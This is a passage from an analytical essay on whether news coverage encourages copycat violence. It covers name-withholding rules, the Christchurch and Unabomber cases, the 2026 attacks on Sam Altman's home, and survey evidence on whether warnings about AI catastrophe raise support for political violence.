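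Supporters also point to precedents. Broadcasters usually don't show fans who run onto a sports field, and newspapers usually don't name victims of sexual assault. These examples show that competing news organisations can keep to a voluntary rule, but not that a similar rule would deter killers. The public loses almost nothing when a broadcaster doesn't show a fan on the field. *Killing the Limelight*, a thesis on mass shootings, calls suicide reporting a "proven template". That is too strong, because the effect of suicide-reporting guidelines on deaths is uncertain.

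### What newsrooms did

Newsrooms have adopted different parts of these rules. In 2016 *Le Monde* and the French broadcaster BFM-TV stopped showing photographs of terrorists, while *Le Figaro* defended neutral, discreet pictures as necessary, according to Euronews (2016). The *New York Times* publishes attackers' names and some photographs, but not pictures of them holding weapons or quotations from their manifestos, Haynes reports. American police have also changed their practice. After a 2021 shooting in Tennessee, an officer held up a piece of paper with the suspect's name instead of saying it aloud.

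On US cable news, presenters and reporters still used the names in 2022. Media Matters' *Cable news repeatedly aired names of Buffalo and Uvalde mass shooters* (2022) counted mentions in the three days after each name first aired:

| Channel | Buffalo attacker | Uvalde attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 32 | 76 | 108 |
| CNN | 14 | 33 | 47 |
| MSNBC | 5 | 19 | 24 |

Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, counted the names only when the channels' own staff used them, and left out guests, recorded clips and live press conferences. Viewers therefore heard the names more often than the table suggests. The group did not report how much time each channel spent on the shootings, so Fox may have used the names more often in each report or broadcast more reports. The count also doesn't cover an earlier period, so it can't show whether the channels had become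 more careful.

New Zealand's main news organisations made the best-known agreement after a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. TVNZ, Stuff, Mediaworks, NZME and RNZ feared he would use his trial to spread his ideology. In a statement published by the NZ Media Freedom Committee (2019), their editors promised to limit coverage of statements that championed white supremacy or terrorism, including his manifesto, as far as open justice allowed. They also promised not to report any message, symbol or hand signal by him or his associates that promoted white supremacy, and to pixelate such signals in pictures. Where possible, they would send experienced reporters.

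The written Christchurch agreement was about ideology and did not mention the attacker's name, though people sometimes describe Christchurch as a success for withholding names. RNZ planned to use the name only when it was material to the story, according to Crikey (2019). Nieman Lab (2019) reports that when he pleaded not guilty in June 2019, the *New Zealand Herald* put his name in a headline and published his photograph, arguing that open justice required it to name the accused.

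The news site Newsroom refused to sign the agreement. Its co-editor Mark Jennings told Crikey that if part of the manifesto became important evidence, he wanted to decide then whether and how to report it. The clause on the manifesto made that possible, because it applied only as far as open justice allowed. The clause on symbols had no such exception. If the defendant had made a white supremacist gesture in front of survivors, readers would have had good reason to know, but a reporter following the agreement literally could not have told them.

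The attacker changed his plea to guilty in March 2020, so the agreement was tested at a much shorter sentencing that August rather than in a long trial.

New Zealand newspapers rarely used his name. Researchers at the University of Otago (2020) found it in 53 of 749 reports from the first three months, or 7.1%, and in two headlines. By comparison, 85% of newspaper articles in the six months after the 2011 attacks in Norway and the 2017 Las Vegas shooting named the attacker. The agreement can't explain most of this restraint, because editors announced it about halfway through the three months. Four days after the attack, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern promised never to say his name, and the researchers think this had a strong influence.

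One of the researchers, Susanna Every-Palmer, also argues that leaving out the name made New Zealanders more likely to support policy changes, such as gun control, instead of just blaming one man. The study can't establish this because it had no comparable group of readers who saw the name often. The government also announced its ban on military-style weapons within a week of the attack, before newspapers had much time to influence opinion this way.

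Many people can see an attacker's name even when few stories include it. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What we learned from analyzing thousands of stories on the Christchurch shooting* examined 6,337 stories from five English-speaking countries in the week after the attack. Fewer than 20% named the attacker, but 47% of the 98 stories shared at least 50,000 times on Facebook did. If most outlets leave the name out, those that use it may attract the readers who are looking for it.

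### Objections from editors

Scott Kraft, managing editor of the *Los Angeles Times*, argues that stories about attackers can hold officials to account, for example by revealing that police ignored earlier threats. Lankford and Madfis reply that reporters can publish all of this without a name. Coverage of a 2016 shooting in La Loche, Canada, supports their point. The press couldn't identify the suspect because he was under 18, but one newspaper still reconstructed the attack moment by moment and described how other students had bullied him.

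The reply works for facts that a newsroom already has, but publishing a name also helps people outside the newsroom find new ones. A former classmate may recognise it and come forward, and a reporter elsewhere may find an old court case. If only police and a few journalists know the name, the public has to trust them to look for failures that may be their own. One clear mention is enough, so the public loses much less under No Notoriety's limit than under a complete ban.

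Who withholds the name also matters. *Killing the Limelight* recommends that states let officials withhold investigative information in the first hours after an attack, passing new laws where needed. Like Guyana's law on suicide reporting, these laws would take the decision away from editors.

Withholding a suspect's name can also lead the public to blame the wrong person. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Lankford and Madfis accept this as a reason to identify a suspect correctly in breaking news. But naming someone too quickly can cause the same harm. After the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, several outlets wrongly named the gunman's brother as the killer. An outlet can reduce both risks by waiting for confirmation, publishing the name once and correcting false rumours without repeating the attacker's name in every later story.

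A third objection is that social media will spread the name anyway. Lankford and Madfis reply that fame-seekers want their faces on every screen and won't be satisfied by attention on a forum. That may be true of attackers who want the whole country to know them, but others may care most about a small audience that already agrees with them. The Christchurch attacker posted his manifesto and a link to his live video on the forum 8chan. Less than five months later, a man who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, cited Christchurch as an inspiration in a manifesto posted to the same forum, according to Haynes. New Zealand's newspapers were restrained in their coverage, but that could have done little to prevent this.

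Even so, the objection doesn't justify putting the name in a headline. People can still find the name online, but a headline would show it to millions who weren't looking for it.

### The Unabomber's manifesto

The hardest case for these rules is a manifesto that newspapers published before anyone knew who had written it. Between 1978 and 1995, an American opposed to modern technology killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. The press called him the Unabomber, after the FBI's code name for the case. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his 35,000-word essay against industrial society. The attorney general and the director of the FBI recommended publishing it. The *Washington Post* printed the full text that September and shared the cost with the *New York Times*.

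The bomber's sister-in-law already suspected him. When his brother read the manifesto, he recognised ideas and phrases from family letters and contacted the FBI through a lawyer. Police arrested the bomber in April 1996.

A rule against naming the Unabomber would have been useless, because the newspapers didn't know his name and he became famous under a nickname. Lankford and Madfis's rule would have allowed them to print the whole manifesto. No Notoriety would have opposed printing it. Its exception for suspects at large follows the same reasoning that the FBI used, but covers only names and photographs, and in this case the best available clue to his identity was the text.

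Publishing the essay rewarded a threat of murder and showed other violent people that they might be able to force their way into a national newspaper. It also gave his ideas a huge audience. The man who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 copied passages from the essay into his own manifesto. The copying shows that a later attacker found the text useful, but not that the *Post* caused the attack, since by then anyone could find the essay online.

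No one can tell whether publishing the manifesto stopped Kaczynski's bombings. He carried out no attacks in the six and a half months between its publication and his arrest, but he had once gone about six years between bombs, and police found a finished one in his cabin. The stronger argument for publishing is that it led to his identification. Shorter extracts might have been enough, but nobody knew in advance which phrases a relative would recognise.

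Publishing a manifesto in full to help identify its writer is defensible only while the writer is unknown. Once police have a suspect in custody, a newspaper can summarise the manifesto to explain the motive and quote the few lines that matter to the case. Printing the rest would give the writer an audience without helping to identify him.

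## Attacks on AI figures and companies: what the cases show

Prosecutors say the man accused of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had written a manifesto, as the Unabomber had. Police arrested him the same morning, so newspapers didn't need to print it to identify him, but they had to decide how much of it to quote. Within days, commentators were arguing about whether earlier coverage had helped cause the attack and whether coverage of the attack had led to another.

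### Three incidents in a week

On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman and left a note that read "no data centers". The councilman had supported a developer's request to rezone land for a data centre, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*. The note makes the grievance fairly clear, but it doesn't show whether the shooter had read about similar attacks.

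The firebombing followed four days later in San Francisco. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), written by an FBI agent, gives the fullest official account. Villalobos alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April the accused threw a lit firebomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators he said he was there to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either place.

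An affidavit of this kind only has to give a judge enough reason to order an arrest, and Villalobos left out facts that weren't needed for that purpose. State prosecutors charged the man with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, among other offences, and the charges carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes incendiary devices.

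He pleaded not guilty in state court in early May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Officials had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The defence lawyer called the case a "property crime, at best", PBS reported, and accused prosecutors of exploiting a young man's mental illness to win a billionaire's support. At a detention hearing, the lawyer said the defendant had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, according to Courthouse News.

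On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. The defence lawyer was already saying that the accused had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but the defence was not asking for it at that stage. No court had yet decided whether the allegations were true.

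Some reports made the official position sound firmer than it was. The US attorney in San Francisco promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the accused had meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The Associated Press's April story quoted the promise without the condition, so readers could easily have thought that prosecutors had already decided to treat the attack as terrorism.

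In the third incident, on 12 April, San Francisco police responded at 2:56 a.m. to a report of "possible shots fired". They found that a car carrying two people had driven past a residence at about that time. They arrested a woman and a man, seized three guns, and booked both for negligent discharge of a firearm, according to the department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). The police statement did not mention Altman, who lives nearby.

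In July the Wall Street Journal article by Ellis and colleagues described a surge in threats against AI companies. The increase may have started long before the April attacks, so it isn't clear that they or their coverage caused it. The Soufan Center, a think tank that studies terrorism, had already documented a spike in online threats since early 2024, according to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026). The number of known threats also depends on what companies notice, record and make public, and after April they had more reason to do all three.

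### The killing of a health-insurance executive

Lubrano (2026) writes in *A Silent Escalation* that the man accused of the firebombing took inspiration from the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer, in December 2024. Months before the firebombing, he reportedly suggested in a podcast interview that people do the same to other chief executives, using the UnitedHealthcare suspect's first name as a verb.

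This would be media contagion only if coverage of the killing moved him toward violence he would not otherwise have committed. He very probably learned of the killing from the news or social media, as most people did. The killing can't have started his hostility to AI, because he had been posting against the technology since the summer of 2024, according to The AI Daily Brief. But it could have given him the idea of attacking a chief executive, or made that idea seem less outlandish.

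The podcast remark is better evidence than a resemblance between two attacks, because he made it before the firebombing. It still doesn't meet Mohiyeddini's standard, because it shows what he was willing to say at one moment but not that his plans changed after he heard about the killing. Investigators would need to know what he was considering before December 2024 and which reports or posts he saw afterwards. Villalobos doesn't mention the killing in the affidavit, but the agent had no need to prove a connection, so the omission is only weak evidence against one.

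If the two attacks were connected, the connection fits imitating a role model better than learning a method, because a gunman shot the insurance executive, while the accused allegedly used a firebomb. The 16 months between the attacks don't count against imitation, since mass shooters often strike years after their role models.

People had begun using the name as a verb for the act, which gives some support to the no-notoriety rule. But The AI Daily Brief describes how the alleged killer became a folk hero, and admirers online must have had a lot to do with that. They would probably have spread the name even if every newspaper had left it out.

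The manifesto, if the accused wrote it, is also good evidence that he wanted others to imitate him, though it can't show that anyone did. Villalobos alleges that the accused wrote that he had to lead by example because he was urging others to commit similar crimes. The accused apparently emailed a version to people at his former college on the same day.

The Associated Press and The AI Daily Brief both quoted his sentence about leading by example, and Lubrano quoted it in slightly different words. A summary would have told readers just as much about the alleged motive without passing on his appeal to potential imitators.

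### The *New Yorker* investigation

Altman suggested another link, between the firebombing and a long *New Yorker* investigation of him and OpenAI published a few days earlier. In a blog post on the day of the attack, he called the article "incendiary" and wrote that "words have power too", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. The Decoder reported that he also wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

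According to The AI Daily Brief, Altman later replied to a critic that he regretted using the word "incendiary", which was a bad choice, and that it had been a tough day. This withdrew his description of the article, which is not quite the same as withdrawing the suggestion that it had put him in danger.

The article could have contributed to the attack only if the accused had read or heard about it and it had affected whether he attacked, when, or whom he chose. This is possible given the order of events. But he had opposed AI for almost two years, and the manifesto allegedly listed the names and addresses of executives, board members and investors connected with several AI companies. This suggests a wider hostility than a profile of one man would be likely to create.

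The manifesto's subject is a less useful clue. Villalobos said its second part was about the risk AI poses to humanity, while the Associated Press describes the *New Yorker* article as dealing with concerns about Altman and his company. But these subjects overlap, because someone who fears extinction might be especially alarmed to read that the head of a leading AI company is untrustworthy.

The most important missing facts are dates. The accused travelled from Texas, and a ticket, a hotel booking or a search for directions may show when he planned the trip. If he arranged it before the article came out, the article can't have prompted it, although it could still have strengthened his resolve. If he arranged it the day after reading the article, Altman's suspicion would look much more reasonable. The date he finished the manifesto would help in the same way.

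His health could also explain the timing. If his condition worsened in the weeks before the attack, as the defence's account suggests, he might have acted in April whatever the *New Yorker* published. Prosecutors stress how carefully he planned, but planning doesn't rule out psychosis, and neither would rule out media influence. A person who is ill may respond to a story in ways no editor could predict.

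Coincidence is quite likely too, because journalists write about Altman constantly. If a prominent critical article about him appeared once every two weeks, an attack on a randomly chosen day would fall within five days of the latest article more than a third of the time. The investigation's publication a few days before the firebombing is therefore very weak evidence that it prompted the attack.

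Altman also put a photograph of his husband and child in the post, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. Like his complaint about the article, this assumes that what people see in the media affects whether they attack. The assumption is no better supported here, though publishing a family photograph doesn't require anyone else to change what they write. His call to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" did ask others to change what they write, and critics disagreed about whether such calls silence legitimate criticism.

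### The address, the photographs and the second incident

Some commentators blamed journalists for the gunfire on 12 April. According to The AI Daily Brief, Roon, a pseudonymous poster on X, wrote that coverage of the firebombing had probably contributed to a second attack by including Altman's full address. The writer Mike Solana argued that showing pictures of the house while attacks continued contributed to violence.

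This explanation holds only if the people in the car were targeting Altman or his home, learned where he lived from coverage of the firebombing, and would probably not have gone there without that coverage.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the shooting had no connection to Altman and that there was no sign that anyone was targeting his home (Fox News, 2026). Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* also reported that the company considered the shooting unrelated. OpenAI had openly confirmed the firebombing two days earlier, which makes it less likely that it was playing down a second attack to avoid encouraging a third.

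The police booking also doesn't support the idea of an attack on Altman. Police did not list shooting at an inhabited home, which is a separate and more serious offence in California. Prosecutors can choose different charges after an arrest, so the booking doesn't establish what happened.

The best evidence that Altman was targeted comes from the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet that had seen a police report. According to Fox News, the Standard reported that the car stopped near Altman's property, that someone fired a shot from the passenger window, and that security staff at the property heard it. Stopping there is more suspicious than driving past, but it doesn't show that the suspects knew whose property it was or that they were shooting at it.

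Journalists handled this uncertainty very differently. Engadget used "allegedly" in its headline, *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house*, and wrote that the house "may have been the target". Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, attributed a much stronger claim to the police, whose public statement did not mention a bullet hitting a house or any damage. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, opened by saying that the home had been attacked twice in three days, and later said it was unclear whether the suspects had targeted Altman.

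Axios also called the gunfire a second attack, right after mentioning fears of copycats. A reader could reasonably have concluded that one attack on Altman had inspired another within two days. If OpenAI is right, there was only one attack on him that week, and the appearance of contagion came from reporters counting the gunfire as a second attack.

Even if the suspects meant to shoot at Altman's home, nobody has shown how they found it. They were arrested in San Francisco, where residents might know where he lives, and they could have looked up the address long before the firebombing. Their phones might show when they first searched for it and which pages they opened. When the police announced the arrests, they said their investigation was still open.

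The first case shows that a determined person didn't need the coverage to find an address, since the accused allegedly already had a list of executives' addresses when he went to San Francisco. (The AI Daily Brief places the list in his Texas home, but Villalobos describes it as part of the document that police took from the accused when they arrested him.) Printing an address could make more difference to someone acting on impulse, who might give up if finding the house took any effort.

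The argument for leaving out the address doesn't depend on the second incident. Fox News illustrated its report on the gunfire with photographs of the house, though readers could have understood the report without them.

### A longer rise in anti-technology violence

Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, believes the firebombing is part of an escalation that began well before the debate over coverage of Altman. Lubrano says that more people and groups have adopted violent anti-technology views over the past 15 years, and that their attacks are of two kinds. Some target infrastructure and companies, such as power grids and data centres, to disrupt the technological system. Others target people who represent technology, including executives and researchers, as the Unabomber did.

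Several of Lubrano's examples come from the same few months as the firebombing:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Incident | Link to AI that Lubrano gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Berlin | A group sabotaged power cables and left thousands without electricity | None, though the same group had sabotaged Tesla in 2024 |
| Shortly before 6 April | Rome | Police detained a man for allegedly planning terrorist acts | None, but the Unabomber's ideas allegedly influenced him |
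| 6 April | Indianapolis | Someone shot at a councilman's home | A reported dispute over a data centre |
| 6 April | Near Bourges, France | An anarchist cell allegedly cut power to armament factories | None |
| 10 April | San Francisco | A man allegedly firebombed Altman's home | The accused man's writings against AI |

Lubrano doesn't discuss the gunfire of 12 April, which is sensible given the doubts about it. But the other incidents may not belong in one category either. Someone who shoots at an official's home over a planned data centre might be angry about electricity bills or noise without objecting to technology in general. Sabotaging an arms factory could be a protest against war. Only the San Francisco case combines an explicit objection to AI with an attack on someone who makes it.

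Lubrano also acknowledges that no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists, and that existing databases misclassify many of them. Researchers have often recorded even the Unabomber as an environmentalist. This is a serious problem for the claim that attacks are escalating, since a list of recent cases can grow just because reporters and researchers have started looking for them. Lubrano may well be right about the trend, but showing it would require applying one definition to many years of records, including years when hardly anyone was interested in the subject.

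Reporters who covered the April incidents also disagreed about the trend, though they were discussing mostly the same events. Quiroz-Gutierrez saw "an escalating pattern of violence", while Axios wrote that there was no clear trend of AI-related violence so far.

If Lubrano is right, there is less need to explain anti-technology attacks by contagion from the national press. Most of these attacks have attracted little attention, yet they have continued, so they can't depend on heavy coverage. Imitation could still spread through smaller channels. The man detained in Rome allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers, and people who already share an ideology may learn about attacks that newspapers ignore.

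Lubrano worries that the firebombing could inspire imitators, partly because some people online approved of it. The AI Daily Brief found sympathetic comments on Instagram with thousands of likes. These show that the accused had an audience, which might encourage someone who wants admiration. But liking a comment takes little effort, and the number of likes is very weak evidence of how many people would commit a crime.

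### Motive, model and opportunity

A trial could reveal a lot about the man accused of the firebombing. The manifesto, if he wrote it, is strong evidence of his motive. The podcast interview could show whether he was imitating someone, and the list of addresses and his travel records could show how he got the opportunity. With precise enough dates, investigators might even show that a particular story changed his plans.

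That would still not show how dangerous the story was. Many people read the *New Yorker* investigation, and far more heard about the insurance executive's death, but almost none of them attacked anyone. A case file covers someone who did. It omits similar people who read the same story and did not attack anyone, as well as anyone whom the coverage deterred from violence. Estimating the effect of coverage requires a comparison with what happens when there is less of it. Jetter could make that comparison in research on terrorism because natural disasters reduced coverage of attacks.

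There are also far too few attacks on AI figures to calculate a meaningful rate. The Indianapolis shooting and the firebombing were four days apart, but this could be a coincidence. If six unrelated attacks happened on random days in a year, at least two would be that close together about a third of the time. Adding the gunfire of 12 April would make three incidents in a week, but it would mean assuming an answer to the question that police had left open.

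The same limits apply to the claim that warnings about AI drove the accused to violence. About two years before the attack, he joined the online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. According to the Associated Press, the group said that he had no role in it and had posted about 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence, though one had been flagged as ambiguous. His membership shows that he was interested in such warnings, but not what effect they had on him. He may have joined because he was already frightened, and other members could read the same messages. To learn how warnings of catastrophe affect people, researchers have to study readers who aren't criminal suspects.

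## Does coverage of AI catastrophe lead to violence or despair? Surveys and experiments

Reading that AI may kill everyone could make ordinary people more likely to support violence, more willing to commit it, or severely distressed. These outcomes can occur separately. Someone might approve of an attack but never consider taking part in one, and someone in despair might stop thinking about AI altogether.

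A warning about AI catastrophe describes no act to copy, so it would not lead to violence through imitation. A reader would have to believe the warning, blame particular people for the danger, decide that nothing lawful will stop them and conclude that force is acceptable. That could take years, so there is little reason to expect attacks to cluster in the two weeks after a frightening article, the period most contagion studies cover. Surveys and experiments are better suited to testing whether warnings lead to violence because they can measure the steps that come before it.

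### Fear of technology and support for violence

A 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence* covers part of this chain. It found a "robust association" between technological fear and support for political violence among American adults, as quoted in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) by Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University. Researchers usually call an association robust when it holds after changes to the analysis, such as adjusting for more variables, but it can still be small.

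Fear of technology is also much broader than fear of extinction. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025) found that 49.2% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work, and 50.7% felt the same about companies tracking their personal data. People can pick up these fears from their jobs and phones without reading about AI catastrophe.

An association between fear and support for violence therefore can't show that news coverage caused either. Support for violence might come first, since someone who already wants to see powerful companies attacked may look for reasons. Something else might cause both. Dolan (2026), in *People who think the world lacks meaning*, reports that people who see the world as meaningless are more likely to support political violence. Such people might also find it easy to believe that technology is ruining the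 world. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, a reanalysis of research from 1995 to 2025, groups the individual predictors into political identities, psychological characteristics and attitudes toward the political system. Any of these could also affect how people feel about technology.

Survey respondents who agree with every statement can even create an association where none exists. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 people who take a survey do this. Of the 1,900 who answer carefully, half fear technology, and 2% of each half support violence, so fear makes no difference. In the results, however, 119 of the 1,050 people who seem to fear technology will appear to support violence, or 11%, compared with 2% of everyone else. Adjusting for age, income or party would not necessarily remove this error. Researchers can reduce it by checking whether people are paying attention, and by wording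 some statements so that a fearful person has to disagree.

Researchers at the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention came closer to the question of coverage by asking people where they got their news. Their *Political Violence* reports that people who used social media, text-based messaging or right-leaning news were more likely to support political violence. People who got their news from television or balanced outlets were less likely to think they would use a gun for a political aim. These findings are also associations, and they concern the type of outlet, not what it reported about AI. But they don't suggest that following the news in general makes people violent, and newsroom guidelines largely don't apply to social media, where use was associated with more support for violence.

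### What the UC Davis surveys found

The Davis team has run a nationally representative survey every year since 2022. Unlike most polls, it has separate questions on whether violence is justified and whether the respondent would personally commit it.

UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports only small increases between mid-2024 and mid-2025 in the share of people who thought violence was justified in at least some circumstances. By mid-2026, support had fallen on 51 of 53 measures, according to *Good News on Political Violence* (Kleinfeld, 2026), which reports that the team had questioned over 7,500 of the same people repeatedly over four years. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that willingness to do physical harm also fell across the ideological spectrum.

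A person who turns against violence in general will change many answers at once, so the 51 measures aren't independent findings. People who keep answering a survey for four years may also be calmer than those who drop out. Still, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings about AI were making large numbers of Americans more violent. The warnings had not stopped. In July 2026 Abrams described the trailer for a new documentary in which someone says that people working on AI risk don't expect their children to reach high school.

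The warnings could easily have had a smaller effect that these figures don't show, because other changes may have reduced support for violence by more than the warnings increased it. The survey measures support for violence against targets such as community members, civil servants and leaders, so support for attacks on technology companies could have risen even as the measured support fell. Kleinfeld raises the possibility that some people have redirected their anger from politicians to data centres, but finds only a little evidence for this and doubts that it explains much of the fall.

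### From approval to action

Estimates of support for violence depend heavily on what people are asked. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, mentions a poll in which 24% of people said violence is sometimes justified, but a study led by Ryan Kennedy, which used AI to ask follow-up questions, found that far fewer people endorsed it. Good Authority recommends asking about specific acts, as the Polarization Research Lab did when it tracked support for partisan murder around the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Pear's *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* used the 2022 Davis survey of 8,620 people to compare what respondents thought was justified with what they would do.

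| What people said | Share who said it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Violence is justified in some instances | 24% | Poll cited by Ohio State's IDEA |
| Violence is usually or always justified for at least one of 17 aims | 25% to 27% in groups of Democrats, 35% to 50% in groups of Republicans | Pear |
| They supported partisan murder, before Kirk's assassination | About 3% | Good Authority |
| They supported partisan murder, after it | 1% | Good Authority |
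| They were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for a political aim | Under 3% | Pear |
| They would very or extremely likely shoot someone if they thought violence was justified | Under 2% | Pear |

The figures in the second row are high partly because respondents had many chances to say yes. If people who reject all violence had a 1% chance of choosing the wrong answer on each of 17 questions, about 16% of them would appear to support it for at least one aim. The 3% at the other end of the table is only about 260 of 8,620 people, so a small number of joking or careless respondents could account for much of it.

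Even the smallest of these percentages represents far more people than the number who act. One per cent of American adults is more than two and a half million people, while attacks on AI figures and companies in 2026 are few enough to count individually. If a survey found that warnings about AI raised support for violence, nobody could calculate from the increase how many attacks would follow. An attack can also happen while overall support is falling, because it takes only one person.

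The drop after Kirk's death suggests that many people who endorse violence in a survey reject it when it happens. Berkowitz and Macaulay expected this reaction after Kennedy's murder, at least until the shock wore off. More in Common's *From Our Archives* reports that Americans tend to overestimate how much their political opponents support violence. Journalists should therefore also be careful with the larger numbers, because a headline saying that a quarter of the country approves of violence could add to the impression that it is normal.

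### Abrams on apocalyptic language

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk, and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it. Abrams writes mainly for AI executives and urges them to be open about risks without resorting to "doomerism".

Abrams relies on individual cases. The man accused of firebombing Altman's home had said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. The leader of a cult-like group linked to six deaths had come to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. Abrams also points to Islamic State, which used a vision of the end of days to justify brutality, and to white supremacists who want to hasten the collapse of society.

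These cases were chosen because they involved violence, so they can't show how often apocalyptic beliefs lead to it. Islamic State also told its followers to kill, which newspaper articles about AI risk don't do, so the comparison leaves out what may be the most important part of the group's message.

Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. In the same year, Pear found that fewer than 3% were very willing to threaten, injure or kill for a political aim. Even if all of them expected the end times, they would be at most about one in thirteen of the people who held that belief. Apocalyptic belief could still increase a small risk, but on its own it is a very poor sign that someone is dangerous.

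Religious prophecy may be a misleading comparison for warnings about AI. A believer who thinks God will end the world can't prevent it by attacking anyone, and may welcome it. AI warnings usually describe a disaster that people are causing and could stop, and the companies involved are easy to identify and find. If the warnings do encourage violence, it seems more likely to be because they blame people for a preventable disaster than because the disaster is so large. But voters and legislators need to know who is causing the disaster and that it can be stopped, so a writer can't leave this out without defeating the purpose of the warning.

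Some of the language Abrams objects to is restrained, such as Altman's statement to a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Altman was raising the risk with legislators, a lawful channel that might make violence seem unnecessary. Cutting "we are all doomed" from an article would change only the manner of coverage, but a rule broad enough to cover Altman's testimony would restrict the subject itself.

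Several recent incidents also had little to do with extinction. The note at the Indianapolis councilman's home concerned data centres. The Justice Department says opposition to data centres was one motive for a foiled plot to attack a sports event at the White House in June (The National, 2026). Abrams (2026) describes a looser connection in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, writing that one suspect had been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centres' water use. Coverage of AI catastrophe is unlikely to explain violence over water or land.

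### Inevitability and powerlessness

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, instead blames business leaders' descriptions of AI as disruptive and unstoppable. The National quotes him criticizing this as "AI evangelism". He thinks it makes people who already fear losing their jobs desperate and leaves some of them feeling that violence is their only option.

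His argument applies to enthusiastic articles as much as frightening ones. A cheerful profile of an executive who says AI will replace most workers no matter what anyone thinks could leave a reader feeling helpless, and editors who worried only about warnings of catastrophe would miss it.

Research on political attitudes gives this view some indirect support. In a survey described by PsyPost, anger was associated with support for antisocial political behaviour among people who believed that officials didn't care about their opinions. But that behaviour ranged from rejecting court rulings to sending party leaders threatening messages, so the result isn't only about physical violence.

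*Life events and change in support for political violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, found something similar when it compared people's answers in 2022 and 2023. Support for violence rose for 14.2% of respondents, fell for 19.9% and stayed the same for the rest. It was more likely to have risen among people who said they had given up on politics, and more likely to have fallen among those whose finances had improved. Few of the life events in the survey were associated with a change in support, and with a long list of events, one or two associations may be due to chance. People may also give up on politics because they have already come to favour violence.

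Powerlessness doesn't always go with support for violence. Hedrih (2026), in *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions*, describes a survey in four European countries. People who felt that society shut out their group tended to support violence more, but their feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken this link. A person who feels ignored might become angry or might lose interest. For readers who lose interest, the danger of an article about unstoppable AI would be resignation.

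Abrams and Veilleux-Lepage partly agree. In the June article, Abrams also argues that unresponsive government and the slowness of democracy make a perceived threat feel more urgent. They differ over whether an editor should worry most about how terrible the predicted outcome is or about whether readers think anyone can change it.

### How an experiment could separate the two

Surveys can't settle this disagreement, because people choose what they read. A randomised experiment with four articles could distinguish the two views:

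| Article | Expected effect if apocalyptic language does the harm | Expected effect if inevitability does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI may kill everyone, and nobody can stop it | More support for violence | More support for violence |
| AI may kill everyone, but laws could prevent it | More support for violence | Little change |
| AI will take most jobs, and nobody can stop it | Little change | More support for violence |
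| AI could take many jobs, but laws could limit the losses | Little change | Little change |

The effects might also combine so that only the first article does harm, in which case Abrams and Veilleux-Lepage would both be partly right.

Violence is difficult to study with experiments because few people say they would commit it. If 2% of people were willing to use violence after reading a neutral article, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, and more than 80,000 in each group to detect a rise to 2.2%. An experiment of ordinary size could therefore rule out a large effect of a single article, but not a small one. It also couldn't show the effect of reading such articles every day for two years, or the effect on the rare person who is already close to violence.

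Distress is much easier to measure than violence because researchers can score every participant. With about 400 people in each group, they could usually detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the effect of recovery stories on suicidal thoughts in the pooled Papageno trials. They would need to measure distress again some weeks later to tell whether an article upset people for an evening or left them hopeless for a month.

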